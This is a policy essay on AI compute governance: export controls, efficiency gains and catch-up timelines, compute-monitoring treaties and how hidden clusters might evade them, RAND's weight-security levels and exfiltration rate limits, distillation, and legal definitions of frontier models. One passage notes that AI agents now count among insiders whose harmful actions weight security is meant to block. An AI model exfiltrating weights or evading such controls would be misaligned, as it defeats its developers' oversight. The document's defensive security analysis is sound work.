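| Use of compute | Efficient system | Shared learner | Local learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | About 10^23 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Research experiments | Unknown, and possibly small once the method is public | Large | Large for the original developer |
| Serving users | Grows with the number of users | Grows with the number of users | On owners' hardware |
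| Learning during use | None | Up to three times the compute for serving | The same ratio, on owners' hardware |

Suppose someone offers the efficient system, with its 29 billion parameters, to 100 million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes:

2 × (2.9 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day

Serving these users for two days would take more compute than training the model did. It would keep about 1,700 H100-class chips busy at the speed assumed for training, and probably several times more in practice, because chips serving users spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Export controls couldn't stop a country from creating this system, but they could limit how many people and businesses there use it. That limit matters for economic and military competition, but much less for the risk of one group using the system to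 design a pathogen.

The shared learner would make chips more important. If it had 10^11 active parameters and the same 100 million users, it would need about 6,000 chips to answer them and another 17,000 to learn from every token. A country with few chips would have to serve fewer people or learn from less of what they did. Its model would improve more slowly, so countries with more chips could also end up with models that had learned from more experience.

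Models that learn locally spread the same computing work over many small chip purchases. A copy the size of Llama 3.1 405B that learned from 10 million tokens a day would need about 17 hours of computation on one H100 each day, though holding the model in memory would take several chips. Licensing officials can refuse an order for 10,000 chips much more easily than they can investigate thousands of hospitals and companies that each want ten.

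Training and inference don't have to take place in the same country. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### DeepSeek and the chip shortage

The best-known evidence against the controls is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Epoch AI reports that the model's final training run took 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, about an eleventh of what Llama 3.1 405B needed. DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well as Llama on most benchmarks.

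DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence that a capable team can do a lot with limited hardware. It is weaker evidence that export controls don't matter, because the H800s DeepSeek used were still very good chips. Nvidia had slowed the connections between them but left their arithmetic as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek bought them while they were legal to export to China, so V3 mostly shows what a company could do under the first version of the rules.

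*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help much more in large training runs. It measures each by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without the innovation. In the paper's experiments on small language models, the compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. Chip controls can't prevent gains like that. But Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek's most effective innovations were compute-dependent, so a competitor with more chips could get even more out of them.

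DeepSeek has described chips as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its late 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company admitted that the model's world knowledge lagged behind that of the leading proprietary models, and attributed this to less training compute. Companies short of chips have a reason to exaggerate the problem, since it excuses weak results and may persuade their government to help. Still, the admission should be taken seriously, because a company harms itself by acknowledging a weakness in its flagship model.

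Anthropic's Kaplan thinks that algorithms drove most recent progress, but that compute may still be the most important resource. These views can both be true if a company needs many chips to discover the algorithms that then let it train models with fewer. In that case, a rival with few chips could have trouble inventing such methods but could copy them easily.

### Whether cheaper training helps followers catch up

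Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of cheaper training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the standard analysis of this question. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level. The performance effect is that everyone can train a better model with the compute they already have. Companies with the most compute benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead even while older capabilities spread.

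Suppose a leader has eight times as much training compute as a follower, and both use the same methods. If the methods improve by a factor of r each year and the follower gets no extra chips, it reaches the leader's present level after this many years:

t = ln 8 ÷ ln r

At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, this is 2.08 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.16 years, or about 14 months. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year gives three years at the low end and about six months at the high end.

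By then the same improvements have made the leader's compute eight times as effective too, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of eight and the follower is always 14 months behind. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, capability depends on the logarithm of compute, so a constant ratio in compute means a constant gap in capability.

The leader will probably buy more chips as well. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If the leader's training compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's didn't grow, the ratio would rise from 8 to about 40 in those 14 months. That is an upper estimate, because companies don't put all their new compute into training runs, as Anthropic's fairly small training runs show.

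This argument assumes that followers and the leader use the same methods. In practice, followers learn these methods from published papers, from employees who change jobs, and from the leader's products, including through distillation. If they learned about each improvement a year late, they would need about 26 months instead of 14.

A follower that learned nothing from the leader would have to rely on its own research. Under Tadepalli's formula, having an eighth of the research compute would reduce a sixfold yearly improvement to about twofold, so the follower would need three years to make up an eightfold gap in compute. The leader's advantage would also keep growing during that time. Chip controls are therefore more effective when developers keep their algorithms secret. If developers share methods freely, the controls impose only a fixed delay.

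The assumption could also be wrong in the follower's favour. A company short of chips might find an efficient method that the leader has overlooked. A follower that started with methods three times as efficient as the leader's would need less than seven months to reach the leader's present level. The kind of break Byrnes expects would help the follower much more, since extra chips might add little to a method that already worked well on a few.

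Many dangers don't depend on the size of one side's lead in AI. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when somebody else has a more capable one. The lead does matter when two armed forces use AI to plan operations against each other, because the better system has an advantage.

The number of people who can reach the dangerous level is then what matters. The next table shows what it would cost to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, if efficiency improves sixfold each year and chips stay at $2 an hour.

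| Years from now | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | $110,000 |

Only large companies and governments can afford the training run at the top of the table, while a small business could afford the one at the bottom. The leader may have a far more capable model by year four, but that doesn't reduce the number of people who can train the older model.

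Pilz, Heim and Brown think the leading developers' head start is the best opportunity to prepare. These developers will probably discover a dangerous capability first, so they can test for it and warn governments, which can build defences before the capability spreads. Export controls fit this plan if their purpose is to delay particular rivals. At the sixfold rate, each tenfold reduction in a rival's compute delays it by about 15 months. The controls can't keep a dangerous capability from everyone permanently, and they don't apply to a dangerous group in a country that can buy chips freely.

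### Agreements that count chips

Some researchers want governments to go beyond export controls and agree to slow AI development everywhere. Most of these proposals rely on monitoring compute, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Governments would use manufacturers' sales records to work out how many chips exist, register the data centres that hold them, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for secret sites. Inspectors would then check how the registered chips were being used.

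One of the strictest proposals is a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because efficiency gains would gradually make the limits too high.

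"Plan A", another proposal for an international agreement, takes the opposite approach to research. As backslashN describes it, developers could safely publish their algorithmic advances because monitors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. Publication would stop any one country from gaining a secret advantage. But it would also help anyone with hidden chips, so AI development under the agreement would have to move fast enough to stay ahead of them.

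Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP makes this harder. Suppose a hidden cluster can train a model using 10^24 FLOP. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cluster can reach it in about two and a half years. If the capability takes only 10^25 FLOP today, the cluster can reach it in about 15 months. One reply to backslashN drew the same conclusion, that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and the pause would have to be shorter.

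Vladimir Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. Matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP, which is hard to hide. This is a reasonable defence of such agreements for the next year or two, but it doesn't help once the requirement has fallen by another factor of 100.

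Restricting research would slow that fall. If efficiency improved only twofold a year, the two and a half years in the example would become more than six and a half. But the restrictions would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't see someone working out a better learning rule on a whiteboard, and the experiments to test it might fit on a few desktop computers. A ban would probably work best on improvements that researchers can discover only in large training runs, because monitors could see those runs, and worst on a brain-like method of the kind Byrnes describes.

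The efficient system would escape nearly all of these agreements. Its 100 chips would draw about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as 120 American homes, and wouldn't stand out in a satellite image or a city's electricity data. A run of 10^23 FLOP is also well below MIRI's limit of 10^24. The draft treaty would require such a run to be monitored, but a developer could stay below its limit on cluster size by using 16 H100s, which would finish the run in about six months. To close that gap, governments would have to register very small groups of chips, including many in universities and ordinary businesses.

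Agreements between companies have a different weakness, which is that customers' conversations can end up as training data. Dean and Larsen propose slowing AI by moving compute from capabilities research to other uses. In one of their examples, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%. To account for such conversations, they count inference that feeds back into training separately, but in another example it makes up only 2% of compute.

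Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. These figures would be informative about a company that trains frozen models. But the shared learner learns from its conversations with customers, so almost all the compute used to serve them could belong in Dean and Larsen's small category. If that compute were counted as ordinary customer service, a company could cut its research by two-thirds and report the cut honestly while its model kept improving every night.

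## Protecting model weights

Weight security is meant to keep people from stealing a finished model, while chip controls and compute agreements are meant to keep them from building a powerful one. A thief who copies the weights avoids a training bill that may exceed $100 million and can run the model without the developer's filters, logs and account checks.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) made the case for guarding weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which it interviewed more than 30 experts. It focused on weights partly because they combine everything that makes a frontier model hard to build: computing power, data and better algorithms. To run a model, someone who has its weights needs only computing power and the model's design, which they may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

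Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design or training data. A company can keep the weights on a few machines and let its staff use them through software that makes copying difficult. Many more people need to know the design, and much of the training data comes from public sources. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its examples were models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

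The policy has three premises:

- A model's capability is concentrated in its weights.
- Recreating the weights without copying them is very expensive.
- The file is large and stays in a few places, so a company can notice or prevent copying.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers a system at that level can probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

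| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who don't pick a target | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that resists copying, two independent layers of security |
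| 4 | Leading state agencies in most of their operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the chips use the weights |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

According to RAND, no company could reach level 5 in 2024, and getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. This is difficult partly because customers want to use the model over the internet, while level 5 requires keeping the weights disconnected from the internet.

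The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to limit the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The levels are therefore best read as informed estimates, and RAND presents them as a rough guide for security teams rather than a pass-or-fail standard.

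### Company promises and government rules

Companies have built policies around similar levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels, recommending about level 2 for a model that could help with biological weapons and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

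Anthropic introduced its stricter security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company said it had put more than 100 controls in place, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It designed the standard to stop criminal groups and other attackers without state backing, but not the most sophisticated insiders.

Some insiders are now AI agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. In November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, partly to improve security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

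Government rules are less specific. California requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, but sets no minimum standard. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so more models will become exempt as open-weight models improve.

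A US policy proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), says there is no agreement on which safeguards each level of risk requires. It would have federal agencies and the national laboratories define hazard levels for AI within six months, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Britain also promises new international technical standards. Its AI Security Institute will publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). That government answer doesn't explain what the standards will cover.

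### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the machines that hold it can send out no more than a megabyte per second, a complete copy takes:

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Security staff then have more than a week to notice that something is wrong. The delay is valuable because it doesn't depend on knowing how an attacker got in.

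RAND found "heated debate" about such limits. Some experts thought they would be extremely useful and barely inconvenience legitimate users, while others expected them to be ineffective and very disruptive. How low a limit can be set depends heavily on the size of the service. Text takes about four bytes per token, so a group of machines that sends 100,000 users 10,000 tokens each per day needs an average of only 46 kilobytes per second. A service with 100 million such users sends 46 megabytes per second, or a terabyte every six hours. A company that size would have to limit each small group of machines separately, and would need higher limits for products that generate images or video.

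The protection also depends on the size of whatever the company wants to guard.

| Asset | Approximate size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, one byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two bytes per weight | 810 gigabytes | 9.4 days |
| The efficient system | 29 gigabytes | 8 hours |
| Added weights equal to 1% of Llama's | 8.1 gigabytes | 2.3 hours |
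| An agent's 10,000 notes, 1,000 characters each | 10 megabytes | 10 seconds |
| A ten-page description of a training method | 30 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds |

### Methods that fit on a few pages

RAND took up this problem two years later in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a company could protect the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper. These exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company can't put them all on one guarded server. The study drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, who found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism is among the most important ideas in the field, and a researcher could explain it in a short conversation.

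Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method provides no model but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much easier to use. A company that had obtained the technique before its publication could have applied it to successive generations of models.

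Anyone who obtains stolen methods still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use them, so the methods are most useful to companies and states that already have these resources, and much less useful to a small criminal group. Techniques that improve a finished model are an important exception. Many of them are cheap, so a small team could apply them to a model whose weights are already public.

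Whoever obtains a developer's methods also avoids the cost of discovering them. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A rival that already had DeepSeek's final methods could have skipped many of the failed experiments.

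The 2026 study proposes five security levels for methods to match those for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds insider-threat detection programmes and formal classification of secrets. From Level 2 up, the main principle is to divide knowledge so that fewer people know a whole method.

A simple calculation shows why that helps. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 0.5% chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance of at least one disclosure is:

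1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

With 20 people it is about 10%. But a company that tells only 20 people has fewer researchers who can use the method, improve it or notice its faults.

### What secrecy costs

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. If Google had kept it secret, competitors would have progressed more slowly until they found something similar. Academics and safety researchers would also have progressed more slowly, because they need to know how models work to study them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should publish, and note that people disagree about whether spreading general improvements is good for society.

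Confidentiality limited outside scrutiny of Anthropic in November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the company, with access to internal training data, test scores and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

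Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they protect. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them, and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than redacting the report without saying so, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they still can't check the reasoning.

The redacted evidence matters because it bears on a safety commitment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who see only the public evidence have a much weaker basis for deciding who is right.

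A British House of Commons committee asked for METR's full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf in a December 4 letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

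Byrne's request is for inspection rather than publication, so Parliament could learn what it needs without informing competitors, provided its members and staff kept the information secret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and urged the US Congress to subpoena the company. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but a few legislators or inspectors add very little compared with the hundreds of employees who may already know. The company also has a commercial motive for secrecy, which is a good reason not to let it alone decide who sees the information.

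Anthropic has shown that it can be more open. On the day it refused the committee's request, it published its models' loss curves and Kaplan's statement about training compute, from which competitors presumably also learned something.

Secrecy also restricts the people who do the research. At the two highest levels, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, companies might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who can't attend conferences or discuss their work may prefer to work elsewhere, and they take their knowledge with them when they leave. California law voids nearly all agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, though it still protects trade secrets. It is hard to prove that someone has used a secret rather than general skill, especially when the secret is a simple idea about how to train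 a model.

### What a model's answers give away

Even if a company keeps its weights and methods secret, a competitor can copy some of its model's capability through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers the company sells. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

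Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

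The second account seems more plausible. DeepSeek has published real improvements in training methods, and a company still needs chips and good engineers to train a strong model on another model's answers. But the sources are anonymous, and both sides have an interest in the answer. American officials want support for tighter controls, while Chinese companies want credit for their own work.

Ordinary weight security does little to prevent distillation. A limit of a megabyte per second still allows about 22 billion tokens of text a day, and the company wants customers to receive that text. RAND's study covers imitation of a model, and its level 3 measures limit how many requests one set of credentials can make. Providers can also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but a large legitimate customer's usage may look much the same.

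Another defence is to reveal less in each answer. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning makes the answers less useful for training a rival model, but it also keeps outside researchers from examining how the model reached them.

Distillation could become a bigger problem if AI systems learn more efficiently. People can pick up a skill from a few good examples, and a system that learned the same way might need far fewer of a stronger model's answers than today's methods require.

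### Experience as an asset

If a system learns after release, its developer also has to protect what it has learned, which can be stored in notes, records of past conversations or changes to the weights.

Notes are the easiest to copy. An assistant that has worked for a law firm for a year might have 10,000 of them on how the firm drafts contracts, which arguments its judges like and what its clients are worried about. They take up about as much space as a few photographs. Because they are readable text, a thief could use them with a different model, without the original weights, or just read them to learn the clients' secrets.

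Conversation logs are much larger. The shared learner's 10 billion tokens a day come to about 15 terabytes a year, which would take almost six months to copy out at a megabyte per second. Anyone who obtained the logs would still have to train a model on them. At the prices used earlier, repeating a year of updates on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $12 million. The logs are less immediately useful than the finished weights, but they could improve several different models.

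Changes to the weights can take up little storage if the developer trains only a small additional set. If the additional weights equal 1% of the original, a year's experience would fit in about 8 gigabytes. The additional weights work only with the model they were trained for, so guarding the original weights also protects the additions, unless the original is an open-weight model. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, so the additional weights may also contain private information.

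### Guarding the three imagined systems

The best argument for continuing to focus on weights is that training is still expensive. Few organisations could afford to train a model that takes 10^26 operations, even with a complete description of the method, but many more could run a stolen copy. Ord expects expensive inference to make weights somewhat less worth stealing, except for narrow misuse.

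If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cost of matching such a model falls below $1 million in less than three years, so even strong security can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. The case for guarding the weights of today's frontier models is still strong.

The case for protecting weights is much weaker for the efficient system, because training costs about $150,000 and anyone who knows the method can make their own. The developer would have to guard the method first, along with the code and the people who know it. Weight security would still matter while the method remained secret, because a stolen copy would run on one gaming graphics card and might reveal something about how the developer trained it. The smaller file would be quicker to steal, but the developer could partly make up for this by lowering the limit on outgoing data to 29 kilobytes per second. Copying the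 weights out would again take 11.6 days, and each group of machines could still send about 7,000 tokens every second.

Secrecy about the method would fail once another group discovered it independently, which Byrnes thinks a small team could do. If the first developer said nothing, governments might not learn that frontier training had become cheap until several other groups knew how to do it. Telling a government in confidence would be safer, provided that government could keep the secret and use the warning well.

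The shared learner fits today's security practices better, because one company controls it. But the company has to guard the weights, the logs and the update process together, and the weights change every night. Moving an 810-gigabyte version to the serving machines in two hours each night takes about 112 megabytes per second. The company would need to let the weights move quickly within its network but only slowly out of it, and would have to protect the links between its data centres. The nightly updates also offer some protection, because a stolen copy would start to go out of date the next morning.

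The local learner puts the original weights on 10,000 owners' machines from the start. RAND's study includes models that run at a customer's site, but the measures it recommends depend on keeping the number of copies small and controlling who can reach them. If each owner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a copy in a given year, about ten owners would lose one each year, and a single loss could make the original weights public. Chips that keep the weights encrypted during use might let owners run and train a copy without being able to read it. RAND's experts strongly favoured this technology but thought it was not ready in 2024.

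Each owner would also have its own information to protect, such as what a hospital's copy has learned from its patients or a drug company's copy from its unpublished research. Owners know what their data is worth to them, but they may not know that their copy has also become good at something dangerous. An owner unaware of this would have no reason to protect the copy more than its other business software.

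## Technology-neutral and architecture-specific legal definitions

A law has to define which systems and companies it covers before it can require testing, reporting or security for model weights. If a system falls outside the definition, none of these requirements apply to it.

An architecture-specific legal definition describes how developers build a system, such as "a neural network trained with more than 10^26 operations". A technology-neutral definition describes what a system can do or cause, such as "software that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen". Most AI laws define AI in neutral terms, then use an architecture-specific criterion to pick out the models that worry legislators most.

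### Three meanings of neutrality

"Technology-neutral" can mean several things, as the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006). A neutral rule might avoid naming a technique, treat systems with similar effects alike, or keep working as technology changes.

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 gave legal force to signatures made with one specific technique, public-key cryptography, in which the signer holds a secret key and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Hardly anyone used the law, and Utah repealed it in 2006. The federal electronic signature law of 2000 accepts any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so clicking a button is enough.

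A rule can be neutral in one of these senses without being neutral in the others.

| Wording | Names no technique | Treats like effects alike | Likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A transformer that generates text" | No | No | No |
| "A model trained with more than 10^26 operations" | Yes | No | No |
| "A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen" | Yes | Yes | Probably |

California's law belongs in the middle row. Its wording is neutral, with no mention of transformers or language models, but it relies on a link between compute and danger that held for one generation of language models.

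The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), distinguishes uncertainty about how existing law applies to new technology from cases where the law clearly applies to too much or too little. A law that misses the efficient system, trained with about 10^23 FLOP, clearly covers too little. Systems that keep learning mostly create uncertainty, since nobody has settled whether a model that changes every night is still the one its developer "trained". A court or regulator can resolve an uncertainty by interpreting the law, but only someone with the power to change the law can fix a clear omission.

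### The case for describing effects

The argument for neutral wording is that a harm is equally serious whatever kind of model contributed to it. An engineered virus is just as deadly whether the model that helped design it took 10^23 or 10^26 operations to train, so a law meant to prevent such harm has no reason to treat the two models differently. But a system's design can affect which precautions make sense, since a company can switch off a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Neutral wording therefore works better for defining who has duties than for specifying what those duties are.

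Supporters of technology-neutral definitions also argue that legislators can't predict which techniques will matter. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. The draft would have let the Commission update the list, but the final Act dropped it.

Brad Greenberg argues in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), a study of copyright law, that legislators who can't foresee a technology also can't know how they would want to regulate it, but broad wording commits them to regulating it anyway. A law covering any software that could help someone cause mass harm might include search engines and chemistry simulators. To limit this problem, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes risks from information that people can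 already find in much the same form elsewhere.

Another argument for neutral wording, that it covers new systems without amendment, holds only if the wording contains no outdated assumptions. The 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. ChatGPT, released the following year, had no single purpose, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models.

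The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, which it defines as numbers that training adjusts. This part of that definition wouldn't cover a thief copying an AI assistant's notes from a year of work, even if the notes contained the dangerous knowledge.

Courts and regulators can apply a broad definition to new cases while a legislature is still debating an amendment. Until they do, companies have to guess whether the definition covers their products. Large companies can pay lawyers for advice, but a small one might abandon a harmless product.

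Companies also design around broadly worded laws. American copyright law covers transmitting a performance to the public by "any device or process". Aereo, a start-up launched in 2012, streamed broadcast television and gave each subscriber a separate antenna. An earlier court decision had suggested that sending each customer an individual copy wasn't a transmission to the public. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, so how the words applied to its service was unsettled for about two years.

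### The case for describing the machine

Specific wording lets developers know how the law applies to them before they build anything. LawAI, a legal research institute, responded to a draft California policy report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It suggests judging a definition by how well it tracks risk, resists circumvention, gives clear answers and adapts to change. A numerical threshold does best on clarity and worst on adapting to change, and LawAI warns that such thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. LawAI would still use one as a first filter, alongside capability tests, exemptions and different tiers of duties.

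Specific wording can also limit the regulatory burden to a few companies. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that an overly broad definition can impose needless regulation on fairly harmless models. But a numerical threshold that covers few companies at first may later cover many more. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks's prediction that Anthropic's proposed threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

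One defence of specific wording is that its failure to cover new technologies can be useful. Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argues in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) that a law about particular technologies works somewhat like one with an expiry date. When police want to monitor something new, they have to return to Congress, which can then decide about a real technology instead of an imagined one.

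This works well for surveillance because police who lack a power have a strong reason to ask for it. But when a new AI system falls outside a law's definition, its developer by default has no duties under that law and no reason to tell the legislature about the gap. The people who would gain most from closing the gap may not know the system exists.

An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the rules. Under the Great American AI Act, a House proposal from June 2026, transparency and audit duties for frontier developers would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. But if Congress failed to agree, the country would lose rules that still worked for most models. Three years is also a long time to wait for a review when training efficiency improves so quickly.

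### What counts as a general-purpose model

The laws in force and the main federal proposals have much in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that four measures for frontier developers appear repeatedly in American and foreign legislation. There is less agreement about which models and companies these measures should cover. Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of companies as an open question even in California, where the law is already in effect.

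All the texts start with a broad definition of AI. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Under this definition, the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can qualify whether or not it keeps learning.

California's definition of an AI model, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is similar but leaves out adaptiveness. The omission probably makes no difference, because the definition doesn't require a model to stay fixed. The FRONTIER Act borrows its definition from a 2020 federal law, which refers to "human-defined objectives". People could dispute whether that covers a system that set its own goals, though its developer would presumably have given it some objective during training.

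The definitions differ more on generality. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act mentions training on large amounts of data through self-supervision, such as predicting the next word, but only as an example, so a model can qualify because of what it does, regardless of how its developer made it.

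California law and the FRONTIER Act define a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition suits language models, but the brain-like system that Steven Byrnes describes might learn mainly by acting in the world. Its developer could argue that the system was never trained on a broad data set. The definition might therefore exclude that system even if lawmakers cut the compute threshold to a thousandth of its present level.

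A court might accept a long stream of experience as a data set. The EU's wording avoids that question, but it may make it harder for developers to predict when a regulator will consider a model general enough. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a rough sign of generality, and allow exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't.

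### Where the dangerous category begins

The texts must also separate the most worrying general-purpose models from the rest. The EU's main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It considers criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results, the number of users, how well the model can learn new tasks and which tools it can use. Much of that list describes today's models, but a model doesn't have to meet every criterion to be designated.

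The EU's test also has a weakness, because it compares each model with the most advanced models at the time. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen could fall well behind those models in two years, and so arguably no longer meet the definition, while remaining just as useful to that amateur.

California has no alternative to its compute threshold for deciding which models are covered. An early version of the bill would have covered some models below the threshold, but the State Assembly's committee analysis lists their exclusion among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

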